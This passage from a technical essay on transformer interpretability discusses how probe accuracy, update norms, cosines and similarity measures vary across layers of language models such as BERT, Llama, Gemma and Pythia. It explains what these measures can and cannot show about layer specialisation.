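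The best depth for a task also varies between models. *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models* (2021) covered seven models, four languages and seven tasks about how the parts of a text relate to each other. The layers that best captured discourse differed substantially between models. BART, which has an encoder that reads the text and a decoder that writes it, did best overall, but only in its encoder. BERT's order is therefore best taken as an average tendency in one family of models. It gives no grounds for expecting coreference at, say, 70% depth in a model that nobody has probed.

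### Two causes of a rising curve

When a linear probe's accuracy jumps at some layer, the layer may have computed the property, or it may only have put existing information into a form that the probe can read.

Suppose a token's state starts with a number $a$, and an earlier token has a number $b$. Each is +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The property is whether $a$ and $b$ are equal. Attention in the first layer copies $b$ into a second coordinate of the state, and the MLP in the second layer writes the product $ab$ into a third.

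| State | Information about the property | Ridge probe |
|---|---|---|
| Initial vector, $(a, 0, 0)$ | 0 bits | 50% |
| After layer 1, $(a, b, 0)$ | 1 bit | 50% |
| After layer 2, $(a, b, ab)$ | 1 bit | 100% |

After layer 1, the state completely determines the property, but neither coordinate correlates with it, so the ridge probe gives both a weight of zero. The curve rises only at layer 2, even though that layer adds no information about the property.

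A small non-linear probe would score 50% before layer 1 and 100% after it, so training such a probe on the layers just below a jump in linear-probe accuracy can show that the information had already arrived. If the non-linear probe fails there, the result is harder to interpret, because the probe may be too small or have too few training examples. In the image networks, accuracy rose entirely because the information became easier to read, whereas in language models it can also rise because new information arrives.

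The distinction matters more for deciding which layers to remove than for monitoring a model, since a linear probe works after the jump in either case. In the example, layer 1 leaves the probe's accuracy at 50%, but without it layer 2 would have nothing to multiply.

### Word identity as a falling curve

Li and Subramani probed for the lemma and inflection of the same words in 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1 8B, in English, Chinese, German, French, Russian and Turkish. Numbers from this paper need checking against the version, because its scope has changed. The version that Li and Subramani published in July 2026 covers only these two properties, whereas an earlier revision titled *Echoes of BERT* also covered syntax, semantics and discourse. For English, the 2026 version includes these accuracies for linear probes, in percent, by relative depth:

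| Model | Property | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-Large | Lemma | 91.4 | 80.5 | 67.3 | 48.2 | 30.9 |
| | Inflection | 93.9 | 98.2 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | Lemma | 90.6 | 82.7 | 73.7 | 69.0 | 60.9 |
| | Inflection | 92.9 | 97.4 | 97.3 | 94.6 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Lemma | 94.4 | 81.7 | 69.4 | 79.2 | 72.8 |
| | Inflection | 93.6 | 97.4 | 96.3 | 97.2 | 94.8 |
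| Llama 3 8B | Lemma | 86.4 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 81.6 | 74.9 |
| | Inflection | 91.2 | 97.1 | 97.4 | 97.6 | 96.2 |

Lemma accuracy falls furthest in DeBERTa-v3-Large, an encoder like BERT. The other three models in the table are decoders, whose attention covers only earlier tokens. In decoders with more than 5 billion parameters, lemma accuracy ends between 75% and 79%. Inflection accuracy stays between about 90% and 98% in every English model. Lemma accuracy drops most in Turkish, from about 95% to 25% on average across models, while inflection accuracy remains around 80% to 90%.

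Li and Subramani conclude that models keep grammatical features but move away from word identity as the states become more contextual. They also acknowledge a more mundane explanation. A lemma probe has to choose among far more classes than an inflection probe, and it makes most of its errors on rare words. If deeper states were harder to learn from, the lemma curve would therefore fall first, even with both properties equally well preserved in the model.

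Their results from earlier stages of training suggest that difficulty does not fully explain the decline. In OLMo 2 7B and Pythia 6.9B, lemma accuracy was higher at early checkpoints than at later ones, although the number of classes and the word frequencies did not change. Training therefore causes at least part of the decline.

### Whether the lost accuracy is lost information

A falling curve could mean that the model discarded the information or re-encoded it non-linearly. Li and Subramani favour re-encoding in their introduction, where they describe lemma information as increasingly non-linear with depth. If re-encoding explained most of the fall, a suitable non-linear probe should recover most of the lost accuracy, but their non-linear network was only slightly more accurate than the linear probe at most depths.

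The network may have been unsuitable because it had only 64 hidden units, so its failure is weak evidence that the information is gone. In the 2026 version, Li and Subramani also define the linear separability gap by selectivity instead of accuracy, and on average the gap is negative for both properties. They infer that the network's extra accuracy on lemmas comes partly from memorisation. In Turkish, however, several model families have a positive gap, especially for lemmas. Non-linear encoding is therefore most plausible in Turkish, which is also the language where linear accuracy falls furthest.

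The curves for some decoders are better evidence than the non-linear probe. In Gemma 2 2B, lemma accuracy drops to 69.4% halfway through the model and recovers to 79.2% at three-quarters depth. Gemma's attention only reaches earlier tokens, whose states cannot depend on a word that comes after them. Those tokens can supply a guess from context or, if the model has split the word into fragments, the beginning of the word. Any other information about the word in its state at three-quarters depth must have passed through its state at mid-depth, where the linear probe missed it.

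In the English results, accuracy rises between 50% and 75% depth in all ten versions of Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5, though by only about 2 to 3 points in the two Llama models. So some of the mid-depth dip in these ten models probably reflects how the states encode word identity, or how well the probe learned it, rather than a loss of information. The same argument does not work for BERT or DeBERTa, because their attention runs in both directions and a later token can store information about a word and pass it back.

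### How small updates can make a property unreadable

Because each layer adds to the residual stream, a fall in accuracy has a limited set of causes. Let $w$ be a direction that separates two classes at layer $j$. At a later layer $l$,

$$w \cdot h_l = w \cdot h_j + w \cdot (h_l - h_j)$$

If the updates between the two layers add nothing along $w$, the same direction separates the classes just as well at layer $l$, however much the updates add in other directions. So if the new probe does worse, either the updates changed the state along $w$ or the probe failed to find a direction that still works. The second can happen when the state's components in other directions have grown so much that the training data are no longer enough to identify $w$.

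A researcher can check whether a property found at layer $j$ is still readable at a later layer $l$ by applying the layer-$j$ probe there, keeping its weights and refitting only its threshold. If the old probe does well where a newly trained one does badly, the property is still readable and the new probe needs more data or a different penalty. If the old probe fails but the new one succeeds, the property has moved to another direction. If both fail, the updates between the two layers have disturbed the original direction, and the linear probes have found no other direction that works.

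Even a small update can disrupt a linear probe. Suppose the states have a length of 100, and the two classes lie at +1 and −1 along the probe direction $w$. An update of length 1 can move every state to 0 along $w$, which reduces the probe's accuracy to chance. The update is only 1% as long as the state, and the cosine between the old and new states is above 0.9999. Probe accuracy for a property like sentiment could fall this way in late layers even though their updates are relatively small, but whether this happens in real models has to be measured.

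### The last layer is seldom the best

Accuracy also declines near the top of the model for properties far removed from word identity. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested text embeddings from every layer of several models on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. The models included Pythia, Llama 3, BERT and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often near the middle.

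Picking the best of many layers could inflate an improvement by 2 points, but it is unlikely to produce a 16-point improvement averaged over 32 tasks. The pattern also agrees with earlier results from Odonnat and colleagues, who found the best probing sites in language models at around 50% to 70% depth.

Some embedding benchmark tasks, such as clustering and reranking, compare embeddings by distance instead of training a linear probe, so they do not learn which directions matter. If the last layer adds a large component unrelated to a text's topic, distances between texts become less informative, even though a trained probe could ignore that component. The last layer's lower score on such a benchmark therefore does not measure how much information it has lost.

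Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised in the model's training task, which for a decoder is predicting the next token. This fits the decline well, but their benchmark contains no next-token task, so it shows the last layer doing worse on other tasks without testing whether it does better on that one.

### Flat curves

Other properties show no such decline. In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark probed language models for the locations of places and the dates of events. Accuracy rose through about the first half of the layers and then levelled off. More recently, Raimondi and Gabbrielli probed for the level of a question in Bloom's taxonomy, and accuracy reached 90% early and stayed near it. It reached 90% at layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3 4B, layer 4 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 11 of 34 in Gemma 3 4B. Their fourth model, a DeepSeek model distilled into Llama, also reached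 90% at layer 4, but it is not independent confirmation because it shares Llama's origin.

One proposed explanation for the plateau is that the residual stream preserves the estimate of a property, so later layers need not recompute it. This is reasonable, but it means a good probe score at layer 25 is no evidence that layer 25 helped compute the property.

In Li and Subramani's experiments, middle-layer probes for the lemma scored roughly 60% to 90% on the residual stream but only about 20% to 40% on the output of attention. This is some evidence that the stream carries much of the information forward from earlier layers, and the attention outputs seem to contribute little to the accuracy at the middle layers. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because they averaged the outputs of the attention heads (the parallel parts of attention), and averaging can cancel information in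 the separate outputs.

A curve can also be flat because the labels allow no further improvement. Most errors in the Bloom study confused neighbouring levels, such as "analyse" and "evaluate", which human raters also find hard to tell apart. If the labels for some questions are wrong or arbitrary, the probe would fall well short of 100% even with a perfect representation, and improvements in the later layers would not appear in the curve.

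Raimondi and Gabbrielli argue that deeper layers do more than preserve the distinction. They averaged the states for each level and found that the distances between neighbouring averages kept growing after accuracy had levelled off. But doubling the length of every state would double these distances without making the levels any easier to separate. States tend to grow longer with depth, so the distances should be divided by the spread of states within each level before they count as evidence of better separation.

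Their steering experiment, on one model, suggests that layers with equal probe accuracy are not interchangeable. They took the average state for the highest level, "create", subtracted the average for another level and added a multiple of the difference to the model's states. At layers 5 and 10, the model's text moved towards analysis and interpretation and stayed coherent. At layers 15 and 20, it often broke down into repeated words, although the probe still registered a higher level. The comparison was uneven because the distances between the averages grow with depth, so the same multiplier adds a longer vector in deeper layers. Repeating the experiment with vectors scaled to the same fraction of the state's length at each layer would show whether the layers respond differently.

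### When the basis of a flat curve changes

What a probe relies on may change across layers even when its accuracy stays steady. For inflection in Llama 3 8B, Li and Subramani report that the linear probe's accuracy rises from 91.2% at the start of the model to 96.2% at the end, while its selectivity rises from 4.1 to 49.7 points. Selectivity is accuracy minus the score on random labels, so that score falls from 87.1% to 46.5%.

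A probe on the early states can recognise individual words almost well enough to memorise any label for them. Memorising is much harder from the late states, yet the probe identifies inflection slightly better there. The late states probably represent inflection in a way that generalises across words, while the early probe may depend partly on recognising each word. In DeBERTa-v3-Large, accuracy on random labels falls further, from 66.0% to 27.4%, again with almost no change in accuracy on inflection.

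The same figures explain why selectivity for lemmas is low at every depth, mostly between about 5 and 18 points in English. Knowing which word form is present is nearly enough to determine its lemma, so recognising the word is a legitimate way to solve the real task as well as the control. Li and Subramani take the low selectivity to mean that surface correlations drive the high accuracy in the early layers, but low selectivity would be expected even from a model that represents lemmas perfectly.

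### A grammar with known hidden steps

Nobody knows which intermediate results a model should compute on natural text, so a probe can only test a researcher's guess about them. Parley (2026), in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on an artificial language whose hidden structure is known exactly.

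Each sentence begins as one hidden symbol, which expands into two or three others. Each of these expands in turn, and after three rounds the symbols are the sentence's tokens. Every level has eight possible symbols, and each symbol has 2 rules that produce a pair and 16 that produce a triple. The model receives every token except the last, which it has to predict.

Short stretches of these sentences are ambiguous, because three neighbouring tokens can match a rule by accident. The inside–outside algorithm gives the best possible prediction in two passes. The inside pass goes up from the tokens and calculates how likely each hidden symbol is to have produced each stretch. The outside pass goes back down to the missing token, using the rest of the sentence to rule out symbols that do not fit. Since the rules are known, Parley could also calculate the lowest loss a model can reach using only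 part of the structure. For example, a model that uses only the last few tokens cannot get its loss below about 1.21 on sentences with mixed rules, compared with 0.69 if every rule produces a triple.

The training loss fell in stages that matched these calculated values. Parley trained linear probes for three hidden symbols at checkpoints from four stages and found that each symbol became readable at the stage that requires it. This is a better test of probing than natural text allows, because the probes detected the right variables at the stages where the theory predicted they would be necessary. The evidence is still correlational, since Parley did not alter the symbols' representations to see whether the model's predictions changed.

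In fully trained models with 6 and 12 layers, probe accuracy on the most abstract of the three symbols levelled off around the middle layer. Parley also trained probes to predict the missing token, and their loss kept falling through the second half of the layers, approaching the best possible value. These later layers were using the symbol to improve the prediction, though anyone who saw only the accuracy curve for this hidden symbol could have concluded that they were idle.

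The hidden-symbol probe read token 9, where the stretch produced by that symbol ends, and the other probe read token 26, the last one the model sees. The later layers may well do little at token 9 while they work on token 26. In that case, the hidden-symbol probe's flat curve would be accurate for token 9, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the later layers do little overall.

A flat curve sometimes does reflect layers that contribute little. Early in training, when the models used only the last few tokens, the missing-token probe reached its final loss after the first few layers. The fully trained models had the same architecture, so how much of its depth a model uses depends on what it has learned.

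We also cannot infer from the halfway point how many layers the computation needs. The halfway point comes at layer 3 in the 6-layer model and layer 6 in the 12-layer model, and the two had nearly identical training curves. The larger model spread much the same work over twice as many layers. However, Parley could not get a 3-layer model to reach the best loss on sentences with varying structure, even with long training and wider states, and conjectures that four layers are the minimum. When every training sentence had the same tree, three layers were enough, and each layer used one more level of rules.

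Parley trained these small models on one artificial grammar, to predict only the last token of each sentence. Ordinary language models predict every next token, so they must use each position both to predict the next token and to help with later predictions. The division between the two halves may therefore be less sharp in them.

### What counts as evidence of specialisation

Layers show more convincing evidence of specialisation when one does better on property A and another does better on property B. Both probes use the same states, so a difference in general quality between the layers cannot produce this crossover, although a difference in how easily probes can learn from each layer still might. Two curves with different shapes are not enough to show specialisation, because one layer could be better than another for every property while the curves still differ in how steeply they fall.

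In Li and Subramani's English table, probe accuracy for lemmas falls between 0% and 25% depth while accuracy for inflection rises in 16 of the 20 models. The exceptions are both versions of OLMo 2 7B and both versions of Qwen2.5 7B, where lemma accuracy also rises. A few of the changes are below one point, but most are large enough to support the claim that early layers lose some information about word identity as they gain grammatical information.

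No such trade-off appears near the last layer. In all 20 models, the layer at 25% depth beats the last layer on both properties. On this evidence, the last layers are worse, and any advantage they have must be in something the study did not probe. The missing token was such a property in Parley's models, because the second half of the layers improved prediction of that token after the hidden symbol had become readable.

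A study that aims to show specialisation should therefore probe for the next token alongside its other properties. The text already supplies the labels, and restricting the probe to a few hundred common tokens keeps the number of classes manageable. Both probes should read the hidden state at the same token. If the last layers do worse than earlier ones on the chosen property but better on the next token, they have a specialised role. Each of these two differences needs an uncertainty interval, measured on texts not used to choose the layers. If the last layers do no better on the next token either, the probes show no specialised role for them, and the next step is to measure how much they change the hidden state at all.

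## Measuring how much each layer changes the state, and why late changes look small

A layer's update is the state after the layer minus the state before it, so measuring it takes no labels or training, but interpreting its size is harder. An update can be small relative to the state because the layer has little to do, but also because the state has grown, because a few coordinates dominate the comparison, or because many layers each do part of the same computation.

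### Four measures of change

Write $u_l = a_l + m_l$ for the update of layer $l$. The relative norm is the update's length divided by the length of the state it joins:

$$r_l = \frac{\|u_l\|}{\|h_l\|}$$

This measure ignores direction, so an update that only lengthens the state counts as much as one that turns it.

The update cosine measures direction and ignores size:

$$c_l = \frac{u_l \cdot h_l}{\|u_l\|\,\|h_l\|}$$

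Csordás and colleagues read a negative value as erasing something in the state, a value near zero as writing something new, and a positive value as strengthening what is already there.

The angle between successive states combines size and direction:

$$\theta_l = \arccos \frac{h_l \cdot h_{l+1}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+1}\|}$$

Sun, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, divide it by $\pi$ to get an angular distance, which is 0 for states with the same direction and 0.5 for states at right angles. They also apply it to states several layers apart. The angle misses pure lengthening, but RMSNorm would remove that anyway. For neighbouring states, the angle follows from the other two measures:

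$$\tan\theta_l = \frac{r_l\sqrt{1-c_l^2}}{1 + r_l c_l}$$

The numerator is the part of the update at right angles to the state, and the denominator is how far the new state extends along the old one. With a state of norm 100 and an update of norm 50, the results are:

| Update cosine | Norm of the new state | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 87 | 30.0° |
| 0 | 112 | 26.6° |
| 0.5 | 132 | 19.1° |
| 1 | 150 | 0° |

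A strengthening update therefore turns the state less than an erasing update of the same length. It also makes the state longer, so the next update is smaller relative to the state's length.

Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares whole sets of states. Let $X$ hold the states of $n$ tokens at one layer, one per row, and let $Y$ hold the states of the same tokens at another layer, with the mean of every column subtracted. The formula, as in *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), is

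$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when tokens that resemble each other at one layer also resemble each other at the other.

Rotating all the states together or multiplying them by a constant does not change CKA. This suits comparisons between separately trained models, whose coordinates need not match, and *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) used CKA that way. Within one model, though, CKA can miss an important change, because the readout is a fixed matrix and a rotation could move information out of the directions the readout uses while CKA stayed at 1. *Unraveling Syntax* also cautions that a high value doesn't identify which features two sets of states share.

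### The drop near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues measured the relative norm and the update cosine at every layer of Llama 3.1 70B. The relative norm is fairly steady through the first half of the model, falls sharply near the middle and stays low until the last few layers, where it rises again. The fall is largest for attention.

The cosine starts near zero, which fits a first layer that mainly brings in context from neighbouring tokens. It is then mostly positive for a short stretch and mostly negative for the rest of the first half. Near the middle it turns positive, at about the depth where the relative norm falls. The late updates are therefore shorter relative to the state and point partly along it, and both effects reduce the angle. The layer-skipping experiments in the same paper show a change at a similar depth.

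These results come from ten random problems in GSM8K, a set of school-level maths questions. Ten prompts contain many tokens, so sampling noise probably didn't cause such a sharp drop. But the prompts are all maths problems, so the profile may differ for code or conversation.

The cosine pattern was consistent across all the Llama and Qwen models that Csordás and colleagues tested, but the drop in relative norm varied. Llama 3.1 8B and 405B have the same drop. In the Qwen 3 models the late contributions shrink less, especially in the 14B version, and in the 32B version the early layers matter less than the late ones. The switch to strengthening is therefore the more general result, and the drop in relative norm may be partly a feature of the Llama family.

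Csordás and colleagues give two caveats about the cosine. First, models may store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, a hypothesis called superposition. If they do, a new feature will usually overlap somewhat with the current state, so its cosine will not be zero. Second, one update can do several things at once. An update with 3 units along the state and 10 units in a new direction has a cosine of 0.29, which looks like mild strengthening even though most of the update is new. An update that erases one feature and strengthens another equally strong one by the same amount has a cosine of zero, even though it writes nothing new.

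They also found that the cosine between neighbouring states was high everywhere, often close to 1. They attribute this to anisotropy, the tendency of a transformer's states to point in a narrow range of directions, and consider the cosine of the update more informative.

Sun and colleagues measured the angular distance between consecutive layers on 256,000 tokens of web text. The distance falls below 0.2 after layer 18 in DeepSeek 7B, and nearly half the layers in Qwen3 8B are within 0.2 of the layer before. In Llama 2 13B, the distance approaches zero over the last third of the model. This is the most striking result, because an angular distance of 0.2 is 36°, which is still a considerable turn for a single layer.

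### Similar states with different content

Suppose a state of norm 100 receives an update of norm 10 at right angles to it. The new norm is $\sqrt{100^2 + 10^2} \approx 100.5$, and the cosine between the old and new states is $100/100.5 \approx 0.995$. The angle between them is 5.7°, an angular distance of 0.03, so the layer's change is very small by all of these measures.

Suppose the texts fall into two classes, and nothing in the state before this layer indicates which class a text belongs to. The layer adds 10 along some direction for one class and subtracts 10 for the other, with noise of standard deviation 2. A probe before the layer can only guess, but one after it can put its threshold at zero, five standard deviations from each class's mean, and make about three errors in ten million. Accuracy goes from 50% to almost 100% although the state turns by less than 6°.

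CKA doesn't detect the change either. If the rest of the variance is spread evenly over 100 directions, CKA between the two layers is also about 0.995. If fewer directions carry the variance, CKA is even closer to 1.

The measures disagree because probe accuracy depends on the gap between the classes relative to the noise along one direction, while similarity measures compare the update with the whole state. Most of the state's length has nothing to do with the property, so high similarity between two layers is weak evidence that they encode the same information. Low similarity is also weak evidence that they encode different information, since a layer could rotate every state by a large angle without adding or losing information.

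Conditional probing directly tests whether late layers make small but informative updates, so a study that reports high similarity between deep layers should include it.

### How a growing sum shrinks the angle

Because each layer reads a normalised copy of the state, the size of its update doesn't depend on how long the state has become. Suppose that every layer writes a vector of length $c$, at right angles to everything written before. After $k$ writes, Pythagoras' theorem gives

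$$\|h_k\|^2 = k c^2, \qquad \|h_k\| = c\sqrt{k}$$

The next update has a relative norm of $c / (c\sqrt{k}) = 1/\sqrt{k}$ and turns the state by $\arctan(1/\sqrt{k})$:

| Writes so far | Relative norm of the next update | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 45.0° |
| 4 | 0.50 | 26.6° |
| 16 | 0.25 | 14.0° |
| 64 | 0.13 | 7.1° |

Every layer in this model adds an update of the same length, but the change at layer 64 looks about a quarter as large as the change at layer 4 because the state is about four times as long by then. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) derives the same square-root growth for independent random updates, whose squared lengths add up on average. It concludes that a layer must write a vector about $\sqrt{L}$ times the usual length to overwrite the sum of $L$ earlier updates.

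The same effect appears between states several layers apart. The cosine between the state after $k$ writes and the state after $k + n$ writes is $\sqrt{k/(k+n)}$. Eight layers turn the state by 45° between writes 8 and 16, but by only 21° between writes 56 and 64. A chart of the similarity between all pairs of layers would therefore show a block of similar deep layers even if every layer contributed equally.

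This account fits an untrained model, in which normalisation gives every layer's output the same expected length. During training, later layers could compensate by learning larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues point out that weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, discourages this. *Learning in Compact Spaces* nevertheless reports that outputs grow with depth, and suggests that the learned gain in each layer's normalisation produces most of the growth.

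Norm growth alone predicts a slow decline in which no depth stands out. Between layers 30 and 50, $1/\sqrt{k}$ falls only from 0.18 to 0.14, so norm growth can't account for the sharp drop in the middle of Llama 3.1 70B. It also doesn't predict the cosine's change of sign or the recovery in the last few layers. The $1/\sqrt{k}$ curve is most useful as a baseline. Relative norms that fall faster than it need a further explanation, but a decline that matches it isn't evidence that the layers are doing less.

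### The Curse of Depth

Sun and colleagues build a stronger claim on norm growth. They call the weak contribution of deep layers the Curse of Depth and name pre-normalisation as its root cause. Their argument concerns how a layer's output responds to a small change in its input. For an attention or MLP part $f$, the derivative is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(x + f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))\big) = I + \frac{\partial f(\mathrm{Norm}(x))}{\partial x}$$

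The identity matrix $I$ comes from the residual stream. Normalisation divides the state by its scale $\sigma$, so the second term contains a factor of $1/\sigma$. As the state grows, that term shrinks and the layer approaches the identity, which passes its input on unchanged. Sun and colleagues plotted these derivatives for Llama 2 7B and found that the off-diagonal entries shrink with depth.

The abstract states that the variance of the state grows exponentially, but the paper's lemma only places the growth between linear and exponential. The lemma's formula multiplies the variance by $1 + 1/\sigma$ at each layer, so $\sigma_{l+1}^2 = \sigma_l^2 + \sigma_l$. This adds about half a unit to $\sigma$ per layer, so the variance grows roughly as the square of the depth. Exponential growth would weaken the explanation of why late changes look small, because the updates would have to grow in proportion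 to the state, and their relative norm would not fall towards zero.

A deep layer can be as sensitive as an early layer to what the state encodes, even when its derivative is close to the identity. The derivative compares absolute changes in the input with absolute changes in the output. If a state changes by 1%, the normalised state changes by about 1% whatever the original length, and the update changes accordingly. The derivative still stays near the identity because the update is small next to the state. The Llama 2 plots therefore mostly show the small relative norm in another form.

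The controlled experiment by Sun and colleagues is better evidence. They trained two Llama-style models with 130 million parameters that differed only in where they normalise. One used post-normalisation, the older arrangement, which normalises the sum after every addition and so keeps the state from growing. In that model the angles were small in the early layers and large in the deep ones, whereas the pre-normalised model showed the reverse. The placement of normalisation therefore affects where changes look small, at least in models with 12 layers.

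Their remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input in layer $l$ by $1/\sqrt{l}$. It kept the variance much lower in the small model, and Sun and colleagues report lower training loss at sizes from 130 million to 7 billion parameters. But if the weights stayed the same, the method would make the late updates relatively smaller. In the model of orthogonal writes, layer $l$ would write a vector of length $c/\sqrt{l}$, and the update after 64 writes would turn the state by 3.3° instead of 7.1°. So any benefit to the deep layers has to come from how the weights adapt during training.

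Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) tested the remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters in several ways and estimated how much each model uses its later layers, partly by skipping layers. At both sizes, the model with LayerNorm Scaling used its later layers less than the ordinary model did. It scored better on a set of synthetic reasoning tasks, but at the larger size it got 11.0% on maths word problems, against 13.8% for the ordinary model. One possible reservation is that Sun and colleagues advise against combining their method with a common initialisation that shrinks some starting weights, because the combination weakens the effect.

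A different training method in the same study did increase the use of late layers. It starts with a shallow model and repeatedly inserts copies of the middle layers during training. On a variable-assignment task, the ordinary 1.7B model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas models grown this way kept improving up to the last layer. LIDAS, Kapl and colleagues' version of this method, scored 18.6% on maths word problems with the same overall loss as the ordinary model. Both kinds of model use pre-normalisation, which makes late updates look small, so pre-normalisation alone cannot determine how much a model uses its depth. Training has a large influence on what the late updates do.

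Experiments with very deep models support the same conclusion. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), pre-normalised models improved up to 256 layers and got worse at 512, so adding layers still helped far beyond the depth of current Llama models. Models using LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, even with a learning rate chosen for that method. The findings warrant some caution because the paper proposes a rival method and its 512-layer results come from a single run.

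### Layers that push in the same directions

Late changes could also look small because the layers all push the state the same way. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility using $J_l$, the derivative of a layer's update with respect to the state. The paper breaks $J_l$ into pairs of input and output directions, each pair with its own gain, and then expresses one layer's derivative in the directions of another. If both layers use the same directions, the resulting matrix is diagonal.

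The matrix was close to diagonal for the highest-gain directions in trained models, but not in untrained ones. The study covered 38 language models. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, which have public training checkpoints, the alignment grew during training and was strongest between neighbouring layers.

A linear model shows what perfect alignment would do. Suppose two components of the state start out equal, and every layer multiplies one by 1.2 and the other by 1.05.

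1. At the start, the state is 45° from the faster-growing direction, and the first update has a relative norm of 0.15.
2. After 10 layers, the state is 15° from that direction, and the relative norm is 0.19.
3. After 40 layers, the state is 0.3° from it, and the relative norm is 0.20.

By then the direction hardly changes, although each update is still a fifth as long as the state. When the norm grows through orthogonal writes, the relative norm falls instead and the cosine stays near zero. Reporting the relative norm and the cosine therefore helps to distinguish the two mechanisms, which the angle alone can't do. The second half of Llama 3.1 70B has a lower relative norm and a positive cosine, so both mechanisms may be present there.

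The strong version of this account doesn't fit real models well. It predicts a positive cosine throughout, but Llama's is mostly negative for much of the first half. The path of the state is also far from straight. To compute a line-shape score, Aubry and colleagues scale every update to length 1, then divide the number of layers by the distance between the start and end of the resulting path. A straight path scores 1, and a path of $L$ steps at right angles to each other scores $\sqrt{L}$, which is 5.7 for 32 layers. The score averaged 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. In a 32-layer model, 4.25 corresponds to an average cosine of only about 0.025 between pairs of updates.

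The layers' derivatives can align even when the state follows such a crooked path. A derivative describes how an update would respond to a small change in the state, and two layers can respond similarly while adding quite different vectors. Aubry and colleagues also report that norms grow roughly exponentially with depth in most of the models, which is hard to reconcile with independent updates because those would produce slower growth.

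Across the base models, stronger alignment went with higher benchmark scores ($R^2 = 0.75$), and alignment correlated with scores more strongly than parameter count, depth or width did. This is only a correlation, and better training could produce both. Even so, it is a reason not to treat similar behaviour in neighbouring layers as a sign of waste.

### Many layers making small corrections

In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) propose that most layers do much the same job, so each one only has to make a small correction. They measured the angle between successive states in the Pythia models. In the 410M version, the first and last layers turn the state by nearly 90°, while most of the layers in between turn it by around 26°.

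The average angle in the middle layers was roughly inversely proportional to the number of layers, so it was about half as large in a model twice as deep. If the layers' writes were orthogonal, it would be only about 30% smaller. Liu and colleagues also found that the middle layers hardly change the norm of the state, so growth in the norm is a poor explanation for the small angles in these models.

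They consider three ways in which a model could use its depth:

- **Composition:** each layer builds more abstract features from those of the layer before.
- **Smooth dynamics:** the layers take small steps along a smooth path, and a deeper model follows the same path in finer steps.
- **Averaging:** the layers make similar estimates with different errors, which partly cancel when the residual stream adds them up.

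If deeper models used their extra layers for composition, they would repeat the early steps of a shallower model and then add new ones. The shrinking angles suggest that they instead take smaller steps throughout. Csordás and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained linear maps from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of the 14B model. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, as if the larger model were a stretched version of the smaller one. They tested only this pair of models.

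Liu and colleagues found only weak correlations between neighbouring updates, whereas smooth dynamics would make them point in similar directions. That leaves averaging as the explanation. If $\ell$ layers make estimates with independent errors, the squared error of their mean is proportional to $1/\ell$. Close to the best possible prediction, the extra loss is proportional to the squared error, so it should also fall as $1/\ell$. Liu and colleagues fitted about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of model size and training data, with separate terms for width, depth and data. In this fit, the loss from limited depth fell as $1/\ell^{1.2 \pm 0.3}$.

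The exponent is consistent with averaging but doesn't establish it. In the small test networks, a smooth target also gave an exponent of about 1 early in training, and the exponent rose to about 3 only later. The case for averaging therefore depends mainly on the weak correlations between neighbouring updates. These are also ambiguous, because neighbouring updates would be nearly uncorrelated if each layer wrote a different feature.

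Among Parley's models on an artificial grammar, the deeper model spread the same work over more layers, but the task still seemed to need a minimum number of layers. This suggests that averaging and composition can coexist. In a large language model, a minority of layers could likewise perform essential steps while the rest make small corrections, and an average over layers would mostly reflect the corrections.

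### From the current token to the next one

In a decoder, the state starts as the vector for the current token and must eventually predict the next one. The residual stream carries that vector forward until some layer overwrites it. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) looked for the depth at which the state stops resembling the current token and starts to resemble the next.

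They applied the readout to every layer of Gemma 2 2B on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and checked whether the top five tokens included the current token or the next one. Gemma uses the same matrix for its token vectors and its unembedding, so the readout can identify both. Early layers mostly returned the current token and late layers the next one, with the crossover around layer 17 of 26. In the layers between, the readout often returned meaningless fragments. The change is gradual and happens at different depths for different tokens. In one example, the state at the word "musical" still decoded to "musical" at layer 20 before switching to "instrument". Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B showed a similar transition at other depths.

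This shift could explain why the update cosine changes sign. While the state still points towards the current token, a layer that moves it towards a prediction has to remove part of the existing state, which makes the cosine negative. Once the state points towards the predicted token, a layer that raises that token's score further adds to the existing direction, so the cosine turns positive and the angle shrinks. The match is only suggestive, because the measurements come from different models and none of these studies compared the two depths token by token.

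If this account is right, a switch from one token's direction to another's should also produce a large angle around the crossover, followed by small ones. Liu and colleagues found fairly even angles through the middle of Pythia, without an obvious peak. But averaging over tokens could hide a peak, because tokens cross over at different depths. Aligning the curves at each token's crossover before averaging would show whether there is one.

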